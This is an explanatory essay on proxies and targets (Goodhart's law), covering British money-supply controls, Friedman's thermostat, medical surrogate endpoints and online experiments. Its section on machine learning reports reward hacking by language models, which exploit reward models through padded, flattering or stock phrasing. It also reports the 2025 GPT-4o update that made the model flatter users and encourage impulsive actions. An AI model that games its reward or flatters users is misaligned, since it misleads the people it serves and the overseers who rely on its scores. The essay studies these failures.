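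In September 1971, the authorities introduced a policy called Competition and Credit Control. It abolished ceilings on bank lending and required every bank to keep reserve assets, such as short-term government debt, worth at least 12.5% of certain deposits. Lending was meant to be limited through interest rates instead. The money supply then grew much faster than the equations had predicted.

The Bank of England's *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982) sets out the reasons. Banks no longer had to turn borrowers away, so they lent what customers asked for and offered higher interest to attract new deposits. During 1973, bank lending to the private sector grew by 33%, and M3, a broad measure of money that includes most bank deposits, grew by 28%. M1, a narrow measure, grew by less than 6%, so whether money was out of control depended on the measure used.

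Some of the growth in M3 had little to do with spending. Interest rates on overdrafts changed slowly, while rates on large deposits changed from day to day. When deposit rates rose above overdraft rates, a company could borrow £1 million at 12%, deposit it at 13% and keep the difference. M3 would grow by £1 million although nobody had bought anything. A rise in interest rates could therefore speed up, for a while, the money growth it was supposed to slow.

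The authorities next tried to squeeze the banks' reserves by raising the share of certain deposits that banks had to place with the Bank of England, from 1% in December 1972 to 5% by December 1973. The banks mostly responded by raising more deposits and using them to buy reserve assets, rather than by reducing their lending. As the Lucas critique would suggest, a relation estimated while ceilings restrained the banks was a poor guide to their behaviour without ceilings.

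### The corset

In December 1973, the authorities began directly limiting how fast a bank's interest-bearing deposits could grow. A bank that exceeded its limit had to place part of the excess with the Bank of England at no interest. Bankers called the scheme the corset.

The penalty rose with the excess, from 5% to 25% and then 50%. Suppose a bank had to pay 15% interest on new deposits. In the top band, it needed £200 of deposits to lend £100, because the other £100 went to the Bank of England. It paid £30 in interest on those deposits, so the loan's funding cost doubled from 15% to 30%. In the lowest band, the cost was only about 15.8%.

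The authorities used the corset three times, so it is one of the few cases in which a government repeatedly applied much the same push, though the limits and the length of each episode varied. One way around the corset was for a bank to guarantee a company's short-term debt, known as a bank bill, instead of lending to the company. An investor could then buy the bill instead of making a deposit. The company got its money and the investor had a safe asset, but no loan or deposit appeared in the bank's accounts.

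| Corset | Limit on growth of deposits | Bank bills held outside banks |
|---|---|---|
| December 1973 to February 1975 | 8% in the first six months, then 1.5% a month | From £350 million to £500 million |
| November 1976 to August 1977 | 3% in the first six months, then 0.5% a month | From £320 million to a peak of £430 million |
| June 1978 to June 1980 | 4% up to August–October 1978, then 1% a month | From £150 million in early 1978 to almost £2,700 million |

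The third corset diverted far more lending than the first two. A plausible reason is that lenders and borrowers had adapted. The Bank of England pointed out that markets outside the banks take time and money to set up, so a temporary control might work mainly because people have not yet learned to avoid it. But the third corset also lasted longest, demand for credit was strong, and the government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, which allowed British residents to deposit and borrow abroad. Few banks paid penalties in the first two episodes, partly because demand for loans weakened. The third left 47 banks with £456 million in penalty deposits in July 1980.

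Banks also prepared for the next corset when none was in force. More deposits at the start would allow more later, so a bank that expected new limits had a reason to grow quickly. Between July 1977 and June 1978, the deposits that the corset covered grew by 21%, while sterling M3, which excludes foreign currency, grew by 14%. Hansard (1978) records the Treasury minister Denzil Davies telling Parliament on 6 June that he might bring the corset back and might use figures from earlier months as the starting point. He did both two days later, which removed some of the reward for preparing.

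When the third corset ended, much of the diverted business returned to the banks. In the month to mid-July 1980, bank bills held outside the banks fell by £1 billion, private deposits rose by £3 billion, and sterling M3 grew by more than 5%. These figures imply that sterling M3 was a little under £60 billion, so the bills at their peak were worth between 4% and 5% of it. Some of the growth was returning money that sterling M3 now counted again, but officials could not tell how much.

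### Money targets in the 1980s

Britain had published targets for money growth since 1976, but in March 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government made them the centre of its economic policy. It announced a target range for growth in sterling M3 of 7 to 11% in the first year, falling to 4 to 8% by 1983–84. The corset ended just after the first target period began, so an earlier attempt to control the money supply had distorted the measure that people would use to judge the next one.

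The table gives approximate growth in sterling M3 over each target period, with inflation and output for the calendar year in which the period began.

| Target period | Target for sterling M3 | Actual growth | Retail price inflation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | 7–11% | 19% | 18% | −2% |
| 1981–82 | 6–10% | 13% | 12% | −1% |
| 1982–83 | 8–12% | 11% | 9% | +2% |
| 1983–84 | 7–11% | 10% | 5% | +4% |
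| 1984–85 | 6–10% | 12% | 5% | +2% |

The government missed its first two targets by a wide margin, yet inflation fell. It met the third after raising it from the planned 5–9% to 8–12%. The Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1982) records the new range, which also applied to two other measures of money. A civil service dispute made the 1981 figures hard to interpret, but the Bank's *Operation of monetary policy* (1981) still reports a sharp underlying rise in bank lending.

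High interest rates probably reduced inflation by means other than controlling sterling M3. They discouraged spending and helped to raise the value of the pound, which made imports cheaper. But they could also increase sterling M3, by making interest-bearing deposits more attractive and forcing some companies to borrow to pay their interest bills. A policy that was restraining the economy could therefore look lax when judged by sterling M3. The government suspended its target for sterling M3 in October 1985. In 1986 the measure grew by nearly 20%, while inflation was about 3%.

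These figures can easily produce an example of diverging effects. Between 1973 and 1975, annual growth in M3 fell from 28% to about 7% while inflation rose from 9% to 24%, so the effect ratio (the change in inflation divided by the change in money growth) is about −0.7. Between the first and fourth target periods, growth in sterling M3 fell by 9 points and inflation by 13, a ratio of about +1.4. But oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74, and inflation in 1975 may also have been a delayed effect of the rapid growth in money two years earlier. Choosing a different lag could reverse the sign of the first ratio without any change in the underlying relation.

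The corset presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Each time it was used, it came with other measures, such as higher interest rates, cuts in planned spending or a tax increase. Its announcement may also have made investors more willing to buy government debt, which would have slowed the growth of money even if no bank paid a penalty. The Bank of England concluded that nobody could know how money would have grown without it.

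### Friedman's thermostat

Even many years of exact data on the money supply and inflation might show little about how one affects the other. Milton Friedman, the American economist most closely associated with controlling the money supply, explained one reason in a 2003 newspaper column that compared a central bank to a thermostat.

If each unit of fuel raises the temperature in a house by 5 degrees above the temperature outside, heating with a thermostat set to 20 degrees will burn 2, 3 and 4 units on days when it is 10, 5 and 0 degrees outside. The house is at 20 degrees on all three days, so someone who saw only the fuel bill and the indoor temperature would find no correlation and might conclude that fuel does not heat the house. But without fuel, the house would be at 0 degrees on the coldest day.

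An imperfect thermostat can be even more misleading. If it burns only half the necessary fuel, the indoor temperatures are 15, 12.5 and 10 degrees, and more fuel goes with a colder house. If it burns half as much again as necessary, they are 25, 27.5 and 30, and more fuel goes with a warmer one. In general, let β be the true effect of a unit of fuel and k the share of the necessary heating that the thermostat provides. The slope that an observer would find is

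−β(1 − k)/k.

With β at 5, the slope is −5 when k is 0.5, zero when k is 1 and about +1.7 when k is 1.5. Fuel has the same effect in all three cases, so the observed slope changes only because the thermostat responds differently to the weather.

In the monetary version, money growth corresponds to fuel, inflation to the indoor temperature, and oil prices and other shocks to the weather. If a central bank perfectly offset every shock, money growth would vary while inflation stayed constant, and the correlation between them would vanish. This matches Goodhart's sentence, in which a "statistical regularity" collapses under pressure "for control purposes", but the cause here would be a successful policy rather than a failed proxy.

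British inflation was never that steady, so perfect control does not explain the figures, though partial control might partly explain them. Governments tended to restrict credit when inflation or borrowing was already a problem, which would make strict policy appear alongside bad results. If they responded more strongly in the 1980s than in the 1970s, the relation between money and inflation could have changed even if the effect of money had not. To separate these explanations, an economist needs changes in money that were not responses to the state of the economy, or a good record of the shocks policymakers were responding to.

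### Comparing the three designs

The Texas study can estimate the effect of each pressure on the target because some cohorts were safe while others in the same school were at risk. Its main weakness is that the two pressures fell on different kinds of school. The state could have reduced this problem by randomly assigning similar schools to one threshold or the other. It could also have tested the role of exemption by counting special-education students in only some schools.

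Courty and Marschke's test shows only whether a measure has become a worse guide to the goal. A reward could make a measure less informative and still do good overall, as when weak agencies catch up, or do harm while the measure still ranks agencies correctly. In Texas, researchers could combine the two methods by checking whether a school's official pass rate predicted its students' later earnings less well where exemptions had become common.

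Individual banks offer a better comparison than Britain as a whole, which is a single economy with several policies in force at once, each taking effect after an uncertain lag. The third corset exempted banks with less than £10 million of the relevant deposits, so one could compare banks just above and just below this limit. But some banking groups seem to have moved business from their larger banks to exempt ones, which would make the corset look more effective than it was. The comparison also could show only the corset's effect on deposits, not inflation, because every bank operated in an economy with the same inflation rate.

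## Experiments with reward models in machine learning

Researchers who train language models can repeat a push on a proxy in ways that doctors and governments can't. They can make exact copies of a model, optimize each copy for the proxy to a different degree, and measure the target after every small step. They can always start again from a copy that hasn't been optimized for the proxy, so they don't have to compare different kinds of patients, as doctors do, or different decades, as governments do.

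The proxy in these experiments is usually a reward model, a program that engineers train to predict human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual version, a difference of 1 between two scores means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Engineers then push the language model towards answers with high scores. The average score is P, and the real quality of the answers is V.

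People can rate only a tiny share of all possible answers, so the reward model has to extrapolate, sometimes from misleading clues. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model had learned to assign high scores to answers containing apologies.

### The gold-model experiment

Having people judge quality at every step would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its score was the target. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used those pairs to train and check the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

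The researchers pushed each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n puts more pressure on the proxy but doesn't change the language model. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Gao and colleagues measured pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. They took the square root of the divergence as the distance d and fitted two curves to the gold score, counting the starting model as zero:

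V = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

V = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks under further pressure. Both depend on the proxy and the method. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, best-of-n raises V to a peak of 2.5 at d = 5. At d = 8, V falls to 1.6, the same as at d = 2. If the proxy score rises by 1 per unit of d, as it roughly did, the effect ratio is +0.5 for the push from 0 to 5 and −0.3 for the push from 5 to 8.

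Those numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question, and Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the results afterwards.

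With a larger reward model, the language model kept more of its gain as optimization pressure increased. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

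Independent, normally distributed noise cannot make V fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For instance, longer answers may always be better in a reward model's training examples, so the model keeps giving longer answers higher scores even after the extra words stop helping.

### Equal distances and unequal pushes

Reinforcement learning moved far further from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same improvement or the same damage. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model because that model wrote every answer it selects. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the last one, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

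Some of that distance may have nothing to do with the proxy. Suppose a language model makes ten independent choices between two equally good phrasings, each with even odds, and training happens to make it choose the same way every time. The divergence is 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9, which is more than best-of-1,000 produces, but neither P nor V has changed. Distance is therefore a reasonable scale for comparing two pushes by the same method, but different methods can produce the same distance without pushing the proxy equally hard.

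The two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy score, which is a better common scale. But reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, and it later peaked at a higher gold score. The same proxy score could therefore go with different gold scores depending on the method, which rules out a strictly curved response.

The proxy score (P) and the gold score (V) both depend on the text of the answer, and neither affects the other. If someone typed in a higher proxy score, the gold score would not change. The gold score rises and then falls because optimizing for the proxy changes the text. These experiments therefore show very clearly that the effects on P and V can diverge, but they show it in a system where P never caused V.

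Using a simulated target limits what the experiment can show. Gao and colleagues point out that the labels people give may differ from what they want, and an experiment with a gold model can't measure that difference. The gold model and its proxies were also built similarly and may share mistakes. If both score confident answers too highly, the experiment will count confident nonsense as an improvement. The language models in the experiment weren't capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, so the fitted curves may not hold for systems that are.

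### Why the path turns

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. It describes a system's behaviour by how often the system takes each action in each situation, giving later steps less weight. All possible behaviours then form a solid with flat sides, and P and V each change at a constant rate along any straight line through it. V can therefore switch from rising to falling only when the path that increases P reaches a side of the solid and has to change direction.

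In a hypothetical room, one wall is 6 metres east of the starting point and another is 4 metres north of it. After walking x metres east and y metres north, a person has P = x + 2y and V = 2y − x. The path that raises P fastest reaches the north wall at (2, 4), where P is 10 and V is 6. P still rises towards the east, so the path then follows the wall to the corner at (6, 4), where P is 14 but V is only 2. The effect ratio, which is the change in V per unit increase in P, is +0.6 before the wall and −1 along it.

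The directions in which P and V rise fastest are 53 degrees apart here. If the angle is below 90 degrees and the path starts away from the walls, V rises along the first part of the path. Each wall then turns the path further from the direction in which P rises fastest, so P rises more slowly and V becomes more likely to fall. The walls have the same role as the limited resource in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

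Karwowski and colleagues simulated many small worlds, including grids, trees and a path beside a cliff, to see how often V falls. They generated pairs of true and proxy rewards at random and blended them to get proxies at varying distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, V first rose and then fell as pressure on the proxy increased. That share depends on the worlds and proxies they simulated, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail.

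They also derived a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper limit on the angle between P and V. Under this rule, the walker stops once P's rise per unit of distance is less than the fastest possible rate times the sine of that limit. In the room, the fastest rate is 2.24 per metre and the sine is 0.8, so the threshold is 1.79 per metre. P rises by 2.24 per metre on the way to the wall but only 1 per metre along it, so the walker stops at the wall, with V at its peak.

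But someone who knows only that the angle is at most 53 degrees must stop at the same point even if the target is V = 2x + y, which is 37 degrees from P. Continuing to the corner would have doubled V from 8 to 16. In the simulations, the rule prevented every fall but gave up an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. It therefore suits cases where a fall would be much worse than a missed gain. The rule no longer guarantees that there will be no fall if the assumed limit on the angle is too low.

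### Later experiments with a fixed proxy

The target also fell in several experiments with larger or more realistic systems. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter language model to reply to patients in counselling and to write short stories. The counselling proxy was a reward model based on the preferences of clinical psychologists, and the target was performance on separate benchmarks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a rubric, a written list of criteria, as the proxy. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and measured the share it answered correctly.

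| Experiment | Target, earlier | Target, later |
|---|---|---|
| Baldo and colleagues, counselling | 3.69 (peak) | 3.37 (step 200) |
| Baldo and colleagues, stories | 58.9 (peak) | 54.8 (step 200) |
| *Rubric Dropout*, medical questions | 31.2% (peak, near step 240) | About 28% (step 600) |
| *Better Call Reward*, legal questions | 50% (step 15) | 33% (step 45) |

The proxy rose between the two measurements in every row. In the legal experiment, however, accuracy fell from each checkpoint to the next, so both pushes did harm and their effects didn't diverge. The exact figures are uncertain because the three early checkpoints used only 84 questions, but the overall harm is clear. On a larger set of 320 questions, training made 141 right answers wrong and only 4 wrong answers right.

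*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of the conditions under which the true reward rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then rises. The last is the reverse case that Taleuntum asked about.

Baldo and colleagues also recorded how the language model's writing changed as its score rose. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In counselling, the number of such undesirable habits per reply almost tripled. The engineers applied the same training throughout, but later training raised the score partly in new ways, as happens with the employer whose workers run out of useful ways to raise P.

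The amount of preference data limits how far a proxy can usefully be pushed. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each proxy, they used best-of-n to find the highest gold score it could reach. The gain closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. In their theory, doubling the data adds only about 0.7 to the KL divergence worth using. They haven't tested this with human raters or with reinforcement learning.

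### Retraining the reward model between pushes

After each push, the language model writes answers unlike those in the original data, so engineers can also have people compare the new answers, train a new reward model on those comparisons and push again. Each round then pushes a revised proxy rather than the original one.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that splitting a reinforcement-learning push of distance d into k equal rounds raises the final gold score by βd ln k, provided that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, a single push to d = 20 would go well past the peak and give a gold score of about 2.0. Four rounds of distance 5, each with a new reward model, would give about 10.3. The prediction is optimistic because it assumes that every round works as well as the first.

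Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four such rounds. They used a language model with 410 million parameters, smaller reward models as proxies and a gold model with 7 billion parameters. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive at that divergence if each round had started from the original model. But the improvements became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every setup tested. The constant coefficients in Gao and colleagues' prediction therefore look unrealistic. Training each new reward model on the ratings from all rounds so far worked best.

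The starting point for each round made a large difference. When Wolf and colleagues reset the language model to its original state before each round, results improved every time. When they continued from the previous round's model, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had become less varied, which left the algorithm fewer alternatives to learn from. Blending the old and new models before each round helped on average, but the worst cases did not recover.

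This is close to the test on a fresh unit that could distinguish a curved response from an adapted system. The damage from the first push outlasted the proxy that caused it, so the order of the pushes mattered as well as their size. The comparison is imperfect because the reset and continued models wrote different answers for the gold model to label, so their later reward models also differed.

Repeated rounds can also make true performance rise and fall. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studied simulated tasks such as setting pandemic lockdowns, controlling traffic and giving insulin to patients with diabetes. With several existing methods, true performance oscillated or got worse as the researchers added more preferences, because a small change in the learned reward could change behaviour a great deal.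 The paper's method starts from a human-written reward and corrects it mainly where it rewards bad behaviour too highly, which made performance steadier in most of the tasks. When the researchers kept the repaired reward fixed and trained for longer, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task.

When Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model on the undesirable habits they had discovered, the language model still learned to exploit it. They had more success with penalties that changed during training. Every five steps, another language model examined a sample of replies and could add a penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to reward. The counselling score still fell slightly, from a peak of 3.92 to 3.80 at the end, but the final score was higher than the best score without penalties.

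### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

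Changes to a reward that are harmless individually can cause a problem together. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 5 and 8. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the honest answer is ahead by 7.1 to 5.9. Moving 0.15 of the weight from the main signal to approval leaves it ahead by 6.65 to 6.35. A second change of the same size puts the flattering answer ahead by 6.8 to 6.2. Testing each change alone on the original weights would not have revealed the problem.

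Before the new version of GPT-4o was released, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. In its first statement, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

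The GPT-4o case fits the idea of a second push only loosely. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model since May 2024, and its first statement described thumbs ratings as a normal part of training. The April update would be a push that went too far if earlier updates had raised user approval and also helped users, but OpenAI's later account gives no figures for user approval or answer quality before and after any update. That account also describes the ratings as an additional signal in the April update. Several things changed at once, including the weights within the overall reward, so the update was at least partly a push on a different proxy.

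The OpenAI case is good evidence that more weight on approval can coincide with worse behaviour while users' ratings still look favourable, but it doesn't document that a first increase in that weight helped and a second did harm. OpenAI could test for this pattern by training copies of the same model at several weights on approval, with everything else fixed, and having people who did not take part in the conversations judge the answers.

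## Collections of many interventions and how often effects diverge

Taleuntum guessed that diverging effects are rare. Testing that guess requires many pushes on one proxy, chosen without regard to their results. Medical statisticians have pooled trials in this way for decades, and internet companies now do the same with their own experiments.

### One point for each push

Such a collection can be plotted with one point per intervention, with the effect on the proxy, ΔP, on the horizontal axis and the effect on the target, ΔV, on the vertical axis. The analyst fits a straight line and calculates R², the share of the variation in ΔV that the line accounts for. R² is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line accounts for none of the variation. The analyst can also count the points where ΔP and ΔV have opposite signs.

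Here are six invented interventions:

| Intervention | ΔP | ΔV | Effect ratio | ΔV predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | +1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | +0.7 | 1.5 |
| D | 5 | −1 | −0.2 | 2.5 |
| E | 6 | 5 | +0.8 | 3.0 |
| F | 7 | 4 | +0.6 | 3.5 |

The best-fitting line is ΔV = 0.5ΔP, with an R² of 0.29. Without intervention D, R² would be 0.88, so one intervention can change whether a proxy looks poor or excellent.

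Divergence is measured between pairs of interventions. Only D reversed among the six, so it diverges from each of the other five, and 5 of the 15 possible pairs diverge. In a large collection where a share q of the interventions reverse, the share of diverging pairs is 2q(1 − q). If 5% of interventions reverse, 9.5% of pairs diverge.

R² does not determine the reversal rate. If every point lay on the line ΔV = ΔP − 3, R² would be 1, but any push that raised the proxy by less than 3 would lower the target. If every push raised the target by an amount unrelated to ΔP, R² would be about 0 and the reversal rate would be 0.

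### False reversals and hidden ones

Suppose each estimate of ΔV in the table has a standard error of 1. The 95% confidence interval for D then runs from about −3 to +1, so D may have raised the target. But the line predicts +2.5, well outside that interval, so we can be fairly confident that D did less good than its effect on the proxy predicted, and much less confident that it did harm.

Noise alone can produce many apparent reversals. If an intervention's true benefit is as large as the standard error, the estimate will be negative 16% of the time. A collection of 50 such interventions would contain about eight false reversals.

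Noise can also hide reversals, because most studies measure the proxy and the target in the same people. If chance puts more active users in the treated group, both measures rise. When an intervention has no effect on either measure, the two estimates have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. This probability is 50% when the errors are independent but only 14% when ρ is 0.9, so a collection of interventions with no effect could make a proxy look good.

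Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, describe a way to expose this problem. Analysts shuffle the records of who received the treatment, creating placebo experiments with no true effect, and still find strong relations between the measures. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and compare the change in the proxy in one half with the change in the target in the other, so that the errors are independent.

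### Cancer and chronic disease

Patients with a better value on a surrogate endpoint may live longer even if treatments that improve it more do not extend life more. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar divergence in early breast cancer. When patients receive drugs before surgery, the tissue removed sometimes contains no remaining cancer. Across 12 trials, patients with this result had a hazard ratio of 0.44, compared with the other patients, for later events such as the cancer's return. But the treatments' effects on the share of patients with this result barely predicted their effects on those later events.

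| Proxy and target | Trials | Patients | R² between treatment effects (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer left at surgery; survival without later events (breast cancer) | 12 | 11,955 | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| Survival without recurrence; overall survival (HER2-positive breast cancer) | 8 | 21,480 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Survival without tumour growth; overall survival (colorectal cancer, older analysis) | 10 | 1,744 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
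| The same pair, newer analysis | 22 | 16,762 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

The 0.85 is weaker evidence than it looks, because survival without recurrence counts deaths as well as recurrences, so the proxy contains part of the target, and because the analysis left out one outlying trial. The 0.03 also has weaknesses, since the 12 trials compared very different treatments and mixed several types of breast cancer.

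Buyse and colleagues think the most important reason for weak relations between surrogates and outcomes may be that doctors act on the surrogate. A patient who still has cancer at surgery may get stronger drugs afterwards. If those drugs work, a treatment that clears fewer tumours can lead to the same survival as one that clears more. As with Friedman's thermostat, responding successfully to the proxy removes its relation to the target.

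Something similar may explain the fall from 0.98 to 0.46 in colorectal cancer, where the proxy's definition stayed the same between the older and newer trials. In the older trials, patients whose tumours grew had only fluorouracil-based drugs available. Later patients had more options, so how long they lived depended less on the time until their tumours grew.

Buyse and colleagues give no reversal rate for any of these collections. They call the breast cancer case less extreme than the surrogate paradox, because the usual failure was that the proxy improved without a predictable gain in survival. Two pushes can diverge because one brings no benefit, but this is a different problem from harm. It is also a common risk, since Kemp and Prasad (*Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, 2017) found that the use of surrogates in cancer research was widespread and increasing.

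Outside cancer, the main difficulty is a lack of evidence. According to Emory University, the FDA released a table in 2018 of surrogates that drug developers may use. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), a study led by Emory epidemiologist Joshua Wallach, looked for pooled analyses of 37 surrogates used in trials for 32 chronic diseases and found none for 22 of the surrogates.

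The other 15 surrogates had 54 pooled analyses, with a median of 18.5 trials and about 90,000 patients each. The analyses covered 109 pairings of a surrogate with an outcome. A correlation or R² was available for 59 pairings, and only 10 of those had at least one result that met the study's standard for a strong relation (R² of at least 0.72, or a correlation of at least 0.85). For the other 50 pairings, the analyses gave only slopes or similar estimates, and 26 of those pairings had at least one statistically significant result.

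These figures don't show that the remaining surrogates are misleading. A surrogate may lack a pooled analysis because nobody has done one, and a correlation may be weak because all the drugs in a class work about equally well. The figures also don't measure how often a drug improved a surrogate and harmed patients. LDL cholesterol and bone density are unusually well-studied proxies, with large pooled analyses.

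### The risk for the next treatment

Elliott, Conlon and colleagues (2014), in *Surrogacy marker paradox measures in meta-analytic settings*, proposed estimating the reversal rate. They assume that the true effects ΔP and ΔV follow a joint normal distribution across trials. The analyst estimates the means μ, standard deviations σ and correlation ρ from past trials, then calculates the share of the distribution in which the proxy improves and the target gets worse.

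If a new treatment raises the proxy by s, and we ignore sampling error in the new trial, the probability that it harms the target is

P(ΔV < 0 | ΔP = s) = Φ( −[μ_V + ρ(σ_V/σ_P)(s − μ_P)] / [σ_V√(1 − ρ²)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose past treatments raised the proxy by 2 and the target by 1 on average, both standard deviations are 1, and the correlation is 0.6. A treatment that raises the proxy by 2 then has an 11% chance of doing harm. The chance is 31% if it raises the proxy by only 1, and 0.3% if it raises it by 4. To keep the risk below 5%, a developer would need a rise of about 2.5.

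The risk depends as much on the average benefit as on the correlation. If past treatments had raised the target by 3 on average, the risk would be about 0.1% even with no correlation. So a proxy can be nearly useless for ranking treatments and still rarely point in the wrong direction.

Because the model is a straight line, a larger gain in the proxy always counts as safer when the correlation is positive. If the true response is curved, a very large gain could be the most dangerous. The method is therefore least reliable when a push takes the proxy beyond the range of the past trials.

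Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, extended the method to groups such as men and women or older and younger patients. They applied it to a glaucoma trial with 607 patients at 14 centres, using eye pressure at 18 months as the proxy for eye pressure at 96 months. R² was 0.49, and the estimated risk of a reversal was small. The estimated risk was very low in a blood pressure drug trial with 764 patients at 62 centres, where the proxy was the reading at one month and the target was the reading at twelve. Both proxies were early readings of the target, which makes reversal less likely. Each data point was a centre testing the same treatments, so the results describe one push repeated in different places.

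When the units are small, the estimates are too noisy to use. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* treats 28 psychiatrists as separate studies of two schizophrenia drugs, some with as few as six patients per drug. The proxy was a short symptom scale and the target a longer one. One psychiatrist's patients seemed to do better on the short scale and worse on the long one. The method estimated a 15% risk of harm for that psychiatrist and 2% for one whose patients improved on both scales. The paper presents this as a success, but the standard errors were 34.5 and 30.8 percentage points, so the two estimates are indistinguishable, and the apparent reversal could be due to chance.

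### Online experiments

Large internet platforms run thousands of randomised experiments a year, so they have far more interventions to compare than medicine does. Most of these experiments last only a few weeks, although the companies care about results over months or years.

The largest published check comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 experiments with the company's recommendation algorithms, which together tested 1,098 variants. The researchers used the first 14 days of data to predict each variant's effect on the average daily outcome over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the measured effect. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the variants that would have been launched based on the prediction, 79% also had a clear benefit after 63 days. They included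 65% of all the variants with such a benefit and none that turned out to be clearly harmful.

The reported 95% agreement is not quite consistent with the other published figures. After 63 days, about 79% of variants had no statistically significant effect, but the prediction was "no clear effect" for 86.5%, so agreement could not have exceeded 92.5%. Always predicting "no clear effect" would have matched the measured results about 79% of the time.

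The absence of harmful launches is more relevant to Taleuntum's guess. But the prediction clearly classed at most about 150 variants as good or bad. Zero failures in 150 independent cases would still be compatible with a true failure rate of 2%, and variants from the same experiment are not independent. The test was also easy because the proxy was an early reading of the target, and its 14 days made up more than a fifth of the 63-day average.

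Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts did not consider reversals between short-run and long-run effects a common concern, and they thought published accounts exaggerate them because reversals are interesting. Microsoft, for example, had looked for an experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later significant in the other, and found none. Effects change in size more often than they reverse. At Pinterest, small notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run.

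The experts named three exceptions: changes to how an algorithm judges content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. For a random group of users, Facebook stopped using several quality measures, including one against clickbait, to rank posts. After a month, these users were more active by most metrics and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube made roughly the opposite change, ranking trashy and tabloid-style videos lower. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months.

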